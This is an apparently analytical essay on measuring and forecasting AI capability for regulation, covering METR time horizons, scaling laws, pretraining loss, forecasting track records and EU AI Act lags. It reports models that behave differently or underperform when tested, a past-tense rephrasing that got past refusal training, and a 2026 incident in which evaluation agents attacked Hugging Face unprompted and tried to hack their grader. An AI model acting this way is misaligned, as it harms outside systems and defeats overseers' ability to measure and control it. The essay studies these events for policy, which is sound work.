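METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

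chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

If *k* = 1, the curve gives a model with a time horizon of 27 hours an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under 7 hours, but a 98% chance only on tasks of about 33 minutes. The difference matters because some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of time horizons.

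An attacker who can keep trying needs much less reliability. On the same curve, the model has a 10% chance at a task of 243 hours, and ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That 65% is probably too high, because real attempts are not independent. In METR's analysis of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help mainly with the tasks where results are mixed.

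METR's published figures have risen quickly:

| Model | METR published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | no reliable figure above 16 hours |
| Best public models, on new and harder tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

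The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because very few of the tasks were hard for the model. Failures are needed as well as successes to locate the halfway point on the curve, and if a model completes almost everything, many large values of *h* fit the results about equally well. METR (2026) had enlarged its set in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these took people eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for many of the long tasks were only rough guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure of 12 hours literally.

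In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added Mythos Preview the following month, the model reached the top of the scale, and METR posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. A regulator with a 30-hour threshold could not have told from this test whether the model had crossed it. The British network attack test had given a much clearer result for the same model a few weeks earlier, so an agency would be wise to use more than one test.

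By November METR had built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

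In the November tests, models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization. They are also improving at work that is hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although METR's own wording was milder. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

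### A firm trend and a loose level

With time horizons, the past trend is more certain than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

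A trigger set at a certain number of hours depends on the level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at METR's latest rate this error alone could move the date on which a model meets the trigger by more than four months. (ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.)

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the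 usual assumption held fairly well, which is reassuring for thresholds of several hours or more.

### Why a test can miss a capability

A model can fail a test because it cannot do the task, or because the evaluators gave it too little help. METR chooses among several scaffolds for each model and checks afterwards whether the token budget was large enough. This work takes effort and skill, and a company that faces restrictions if its model scores well has little reason to look for the best setup. After release, users have months to look for it and a strong reason to do so.

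Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A model might act more cautiously during a test or perform below its ability, and either would make a reassuring result less informative.

Evaluators cannot test everything, either. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers got past this training simply by rephrasing the request, for instance in the past tense. A safeguard can therefore pass all of an agency's tests and still fail on a wording that nobody thought to include.

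Success on a capability test is much stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a simulated attack has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget. A rule that leaves a model unrestricted until it passes a test of dangerous capability will therefore tend to take effect late. An agency can partly correct for this by setting the threshold below the level of capability that worries it.

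### Why a high score can overstate the danger

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, which is rare in real work. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR rates each task by how long it takes people who are new to it, so someone who already knew the project might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

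Another comparison shows the same gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its general capability index.

Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months even at METR's latest rate. The choice between tidy tests and messy work could therefore move the point at which a rule applies by that long.

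Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour time horizon as the ability to replace an employee for three days. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks because, as in the tidy tests, an attacker can check whether an attempt worked, and a failed attempt often has few consequences. Research inside a company also shows what models do with the instructions and tools employees happen to give them, and the models may be capable of much more.

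A system may also have an ability that it never uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from how likely it is to do it, and notes that completing a test task is weak evidence by itself of when a system will attempt the same thing elsewhere. The danger also depends on the permissions people give the system. For example, a model that can break into a network is more dangerous with an open internet connection than without one.

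The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls all of this an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and what happens in the real world. Bengio and colleagues describe current methods as unreliable for assessing both what models can do and how they tend to behave. They conclude that understanding the risk in practice requires studying real deployments, including how different users interact with a system and what results. Regulators would get better evidence this way, but only after release, so an agency that insists on it accepts a longer delay.

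### The arithmetic of a late response

Capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during the lag, where *L* is the length of the lag and *d* is the time capability takes to double. A regulator therefore has to set the trigger at the dangerous level divided by that factor.

Suppose that danger begins when models can complete 320-hour tasks, which is eight weeks of full-time work, and that the response takes 18 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 32 in that time, so the trigger must sit at 10 hours. If they double every seven months, they grow by a factor of about 6, and the trigger can wait until about 54 hours. (The figures are only illustrative. A time horizon is not a measure of danger, and nobody has shown that anything in particular happens at 320 hours.)

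Because the rule takes effect after a lag, the regulator cannot set the trigger without assuming how fast capability will grow. Even if the rule mentions only observed test results, choosing its threshold involves a forecast, as it does with Svensson's interest-rate rule.

The forecast can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the regulator assumes a doubling time of seven months and sets the trigger at 54 hours, but the true doubling time is 3.6 months. Models then reach the dangerous level about nine months after they meet the trigger, and the rule takes effect roughly nine months too late, when the time horizon is over 1,700 hours. If the regulator instead assumes 3.6 months and sets the trigger at 10 hours, but the true doubling time is seven months, the rule takes effect about 17 months before models reach the dangerous level.

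Measurement error makes this worse. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, contains both possible triggers, 10 and 54 hours, so a regulator could not have used METR's test to determine with confidence whether the model had passed either one. The law would have to specify what happens then, or it would invite a lawsuit over statistics just when the rules might be needed. If it required confidence that the model was over the line, neither trigger would have applied in February 2026, but if it required confidence that the model was under the line to exempt it, both would have.

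### Real lags: the European Union's AI Act

An 18-month response is not especially slow by the standards of legislation. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Legislators added these during the negotiations, which were still under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The duties began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after that release, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, a year later. (The heaviest ones fall on models above a threshold of training compute, so they do not wait for a test of capability.)

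Other parts of the Act are taking longer. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had asked for more time largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

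The first postponement alone is 16 months. In that time, a capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 22-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about fivefold. These figures overstate what the delay means for these particular rules, since software no more capable than it was in 2021 can still screen applicants unfairly. A similar delay would be a more serious problem for a law of the same type meant to handle fast-growing capabilities.

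The EU can move faster. The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and the ban on 2 December, just over four months later. A ban on a narrow, visible harm is easier to apply than a rulebook for many industries.

The table shows where the trigger would have to sit for responses of different lengths, if danger still began at 320 hours.

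| Response time | Real process of about this length | Trigger if doubling takes 3.6 months | Trigger if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Review before wider release under the American order of June 2026 | 264 hours | 290 hours |
| 4 months | EU nudification ban, from the amendment taking effect | 148 hours | 215 hours |
| 18 months | None (the example above) | 10 hours | 54 hours |
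| 40 months | EU high-risk duties, from the Act entering into force | 9 minutes | 6 hours |

With a one-month response, the two growth rates put the trigger at almost the same level, so the regulator hardly needs to forecast. With a 40-month response, the two levels differ by a factor of about 42. The faster rate would put the trigger at nine-minute tasks, which the best models had passed well before March 2025. A shorter response time makes the rule arrive sooner and makes the trigger depend less on guessing the growth rate correctly.

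### What the Hugging Face incident proves

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a large group of agents that attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

This is stronger evidence than a test score because the agents broke into a real company's systems rather than a simulation, and did so without being told to. Acting without instructions shows a tendency as well as an ability. Regulators learn little about tendencies from ordinary capability tests, because the evaluator normally asks the model to carry out the attack.

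The incident also happened during an evaluation, whereas a rule that requires tests before release is based on the assumption that testing is safe. Such a rule would have applied too late to prevent the break-in. To cover a case like this, a regulator would need to impose duties that apply while the developer is still building and testing its systems.

But a single event leaves many questions unanswered. The Decoder lists some that METR thinks an investigation of such an incident should answer, including which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also want to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An agency that waited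 for the answers would add that time to the delay before its rules apply, though narrower early findings could support a temporary measure.

The answers would also affect what the agency should do. If a single flawed training method caused the behaviour, the agency could require developers to stop using it. If the behaviour tends to appear whenever companies train capable agents to score well, a much broader restriction would make sense. Amodei leans toward the second explanation and reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents make a fault specific to OpenAI less likely, but do not identify the cause.

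Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The other is the incident, which makes Amodei worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast goes beyond what the agents did in July. It assumes that capability keeps growing quickly and that future agents behave about as badly.

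Time horizons would grow by a factor of 3 to 10 over those 6 to 12 months at METR's latest doubling time, and by a factor of 2 to 3 at the older doubling time of seven months. The July incident doesn't show whether growth of that size is enough to get from one company's systems to the whole internet, which would also depend on how well everyone else had defended their computers by then. A sceptic can therefore accept the facts of the incident and still reject the projection. Amodei's supporters can reply that the only observation that could settle the matter is the attack itself, which the projection dates to March 2027 at the earliest.

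## Forecasting capability: methods and track record

Amodei's projection extends a recent trend and adds a judgement about how future agents will behave. Before relying on such a forecast, a regulator would want to know how earlier ones turned out. Forecasters predict AI capabilities in four main ways.

| Method | Input | Output | How far ahead | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned number of operations | Expected loss, and from it a rough level of capability | A year or two, if the developer's plans are known | Better algorithms get more out of the same compute |
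| Pretraining loss | Loss measured during or after pretraining | Strength of the model before reinforcement learning | Weeks or months | Later training adds ability that loss does not register |
| Benchmark trends | Past scores and release dates | Date when scores will reach some level | Months to a couple of years | The test runs out of hard questions, or the pace changes |
| Expert judgement | Whatever the forecasters know | A probability or date for almost anything | Any distance | Forecasters expect too little change, and forecasts of harm are hard to score |

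### Predicting from training compute

A *scaling law* is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Kaplan helped to establish the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A later version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

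loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations. The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which more compute cannot reduce.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The equation predicts a loss of 1.94 for this model. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, the predicted loss is 1.86. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.81, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

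Because the curve is smooth, a developer can fit it to small training runs and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but acknowledged that some other abilities were still hard to predict.

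OpenAI could do this because it used the same training method for the small runs and the large one. When the method improves, the numbers in the equation change. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it far more text. Chinchilla scores 111 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and Gopher scores 104. The margins of error overlap, but DeepMind's own tests also favoured Chinchilla. A forecast based only on compute would have rated the two models about equal.

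Improvements like this compound. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a developer can match an old model with 1/*g*^*t* of its compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, with a range of 7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25 across the interval. A fixed compute figure therefore goes out of date, at a rate that is known only roughly.

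Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out where the gains come from. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. That is near the slow end of the earlier estimate.

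But these were tiny runs of up to 10^19 operations, and the result may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for big models, and that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a related problem. A new design might save only a tenth of the compute in a small run but make a large run four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only at small scale would miss most of the benefit.

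In December 2026 Kaplan gave the clearest evidence so far that training compute is a poor guide to capability when comparing models from different companies or years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of those models advanced the frontier, though several American laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that recent gains owed a lot to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

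The pseudonymous backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out that later stage of training. A reply to the post notes that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments and for generating training data. A count of the operations in one training run excludes the compute used for those purposes.

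### Predicting from pretraining loss

Loss measures the result of pretraining, so it reflects gains from better data or a better design as well as gains from more compute. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average over the text is the loss, also called *log-perplexity*. OpenAI measured a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

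AI companies had mostly kept their models' loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported them for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026). They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the older line in February would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November. On the newer line it fell by about 0.12, a drop that would have taken until 2031 at the older pace.

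The exact size of the break is uncertain. METR puts it at 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz also says the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, though, so it would not explain a break in 2026.

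If the break is real, its cause affects what forecasters should expect next. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved the problem, it applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the fast decline should slow when the backlog runs out. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, as Amodei believes, the decline could continue or get steeper.

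Anthropic's own loss figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provide a little evidence (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 that autumn, or roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year, close to the earlier pace. Loss for Anthropic's unreleased models fell faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but that is a very short period.

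METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had kept improving while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation fairly well without ruling out the other one. (The two companies test on different text, so their losses cannot be compared directly.)

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave the forecaster a long way from a forecast of capability. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 gives the numbers:

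| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. On Epoch's own version of the index, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, from GPT-5, released 14 months later. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, so a forecaster using loss alone would have ranked it strongest, but it scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in ways that loss doesn't capture. All three have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

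The main reason is reinforcement learning, which produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching break. Three METR researchers suggest in a short note, which Techkoll summarises, that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly moves, and slower progress in it could hide the effect of a large fall in loss. This is still a hypothesis, but whether or not it is right, a forecaster cannot convert a given fall in loss into a fixed gain in capability.

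Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scores at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A forecaster watching only loss would therefore have missed roughly half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for leading companies' closed models.

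Part of Pachocki's case for loss still holds. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, remains useful after ordinary tests become too easy, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a useful early sign that stronger models are on the way, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will be able to do, which is what a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

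### Extending benchmark trends

A forecaster can avoid the conversion problem by extrapolating test scores directly, since the scores already include the effects of reinforcement learning. The simplest method, drawing a straight line through past scores, fails on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam introduced in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A straight line through those scores passes 100% in 2024, but GPT-4o scored 88.7% that year. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

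A new test has the opposite problem, because nearly every model fails nearly every question and there is no trend to extend. The useful period in between may last only a few years.

Researchers deal with this by combining tests of different difficulty into an index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for one built from mathematics tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

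where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, provided that other models link their tests. When one test becomes too easy, harder ones can carry on the series.

To check whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI used this index, its general capability index, METR's time horizons and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, recorded how badly the curve predicted the later data, then added one more data point and repeated this. The main test was accuracy up to six months ahead. This is a fair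 way to judge a forecasting method, because a flexible curve can always be made to match the data it was fitted to.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This seriously limits forecasts several years ahead, because curves that agree over six months can be far apart after three years.

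The winning method also has a limitation, because a forecaster can fit separate lines for reasoning models only after such models exist. In early 2024, a straight line through the available data was a sensible choice, but it soon proved wrong.

A change in a trend can take time to detect. When METR first reported that time horizons were doubling every seven months, it mentioned that the pace since 2024 might be closer to one doubling every three to five months, based on six data points. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that a later update, with more models, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. The headline forecast implied growth of about 3.3 times a year, while the recent pace was more than 10 times a year.

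Analysts who agree that the pace changed can also disagree about the next year. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, split the Epoch index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Many people attribute this later change to AI coding agents helping to build new models, which would suggest further acceleration. But nostalgebraist raises the possibility that Anthropic was getting the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten earlier. If so, the sensible forecast is a fast but steady pace.

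Epoch AI's fourth measure, the WeirdML index, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not concentrated on in training. The measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. A forecaster can extend those trends with some confidence to cyberattacks, where success is also easy to check, but extending them to persuasion or laboratory biology is riskier.

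### Asking experts and running tournaments

People can forecast things that no trend covers. In a forecasting tournament, organisers write questions with definite answers, such as whether an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain year. Participants give probabilities, and the organisers score them when the answer is known. A common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

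In an early test of AI forecasting, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI test scores in 2021. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports the results. Forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. They also underestimated the best score on MMLU, expecting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. They overestimated the best score on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

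The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the institute's scores for the questions that had come due. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

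| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, though the experts gave probabilities two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores were about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. The four errors are related, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four questions wrong. Across the whole tournament, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

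In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September.

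Todd's review is some evidence that regulators should listen to company leaders, who see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to train. But 18 months is too short to tell whether these leaders are skilled forecasters or just habitually predict fast progress, which looks like skill when progress is fast. They also have a financial incentive to make exciting forecasts, which attract investors.

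Forecasts have also overestimated progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later radiologists were still in demand. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) described very rapid progress. In early 2026 the group found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as it had predicted.

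A trial that METR ran in 2025 is more instructive because it compared forecasts with a controlled experiment. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, machine-learning experts 38%, and the programmers themselves 24%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. (They used tools from early 2025, which later ones have far surpassed.)

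Most of the big underestimates concern test scores, while several of the overestimates concern what happens when people use AI at work. This fits the fact that test tasks are more clearly defined than most real work. The pattern isn't reliable, however, because revenue forecasts were also too low, and revenue depends on people finding the product useful.

The track record for forecasts of harm is much thinner. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated content, as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, studied that year's British, French and European Parliament elections. It found 27 pieces of viral AI-generated content and no evidence that they had changed a result. The warning may have been exaggerated, or it may have led people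 to take precautions. The ranking also gave no probabilities to score.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of biology and biosecurity experts on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect that capability until after 2030. When the institute had the test run, it found that a model released in April 2025 already had that capability.

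The experts learned within months that their forecast of the capability was at least five years too slow. They may never find out whether the 1.5% estimate of annual risk was right. If it is, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86%. If the true figure is 0.3%, the chance is 97%. These chances are so close that a decade without an epidemic would be very weak evidence about which figure is right.

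### How AI forecasts compare with inflation forecasts

The Fed's December 2021 inflation projection was too low by more than three percentage points, so inflation was over twice what officials expected. The worst AI misses are larger. In 2022, the best score on competition mathematics was four times the forecast. The different units make a fair comparison difficult, but regardless of units, inflation usually comes back toward its target, partly because the central bank pushes it there, so an error for one year need not make the forecast for three years ahead much worse. AI capability has no such target, so errors in forecasting its growth can compound. If a forecaster assumes that time horizons double every seven months when they actually double every 3.5, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 11 after two.

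Forecasts of AI test results have also mostly erred in one direction, by underestimating progress. Predicting faster progress to correct for this bias could lead to the opposite error. The Fed changed its strategy in 2020 after years of expecting too much inflation, and within months it faced the opposite problem. AI forecasters who raise their estimates after reading Todd could make a similar mistake if the recent gains from reinforcement learning turn out to be temporary.

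Sudden breaks cause trouble for both inflation and AI forecasts. Standard inflation models assumed that inflation would return to target after any shock, and AI trend lines assume that the recent pace of progress will continue. Both work well for long periods, so people trust them even when conditions change. Adding more data from before the break does not help much.

Inflation forecasters clearly learn of their mistakes sooner than AI forecasters do. By the spring of 2021, the Fed could see that prices were rising faster than it had projected, though it chose to discount the evidence. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster around February 2026, but outsiders did not see the figures until November. The Forecasting Research Institute published its scores three years after the tournament.

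Some of this delay is avoidable. AI companies already measure loss, and an outside body could test every developer's models on the same private text and publish the results each quarter, as statistical offices do with prices. The results would need an agreed correction for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and companies would give up some commercial secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic have now given up part of that secrecy by publishing their own figures, and Mowshowitz has called on Google to do the same.

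## The costs of acting too early and too late

A regulator can have good reason to act on a forecast that is probably wrong, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down. How sure the regulator needs to be depends on how much harm acting too early would do compared with acting too late.

### How likely is likely enough?

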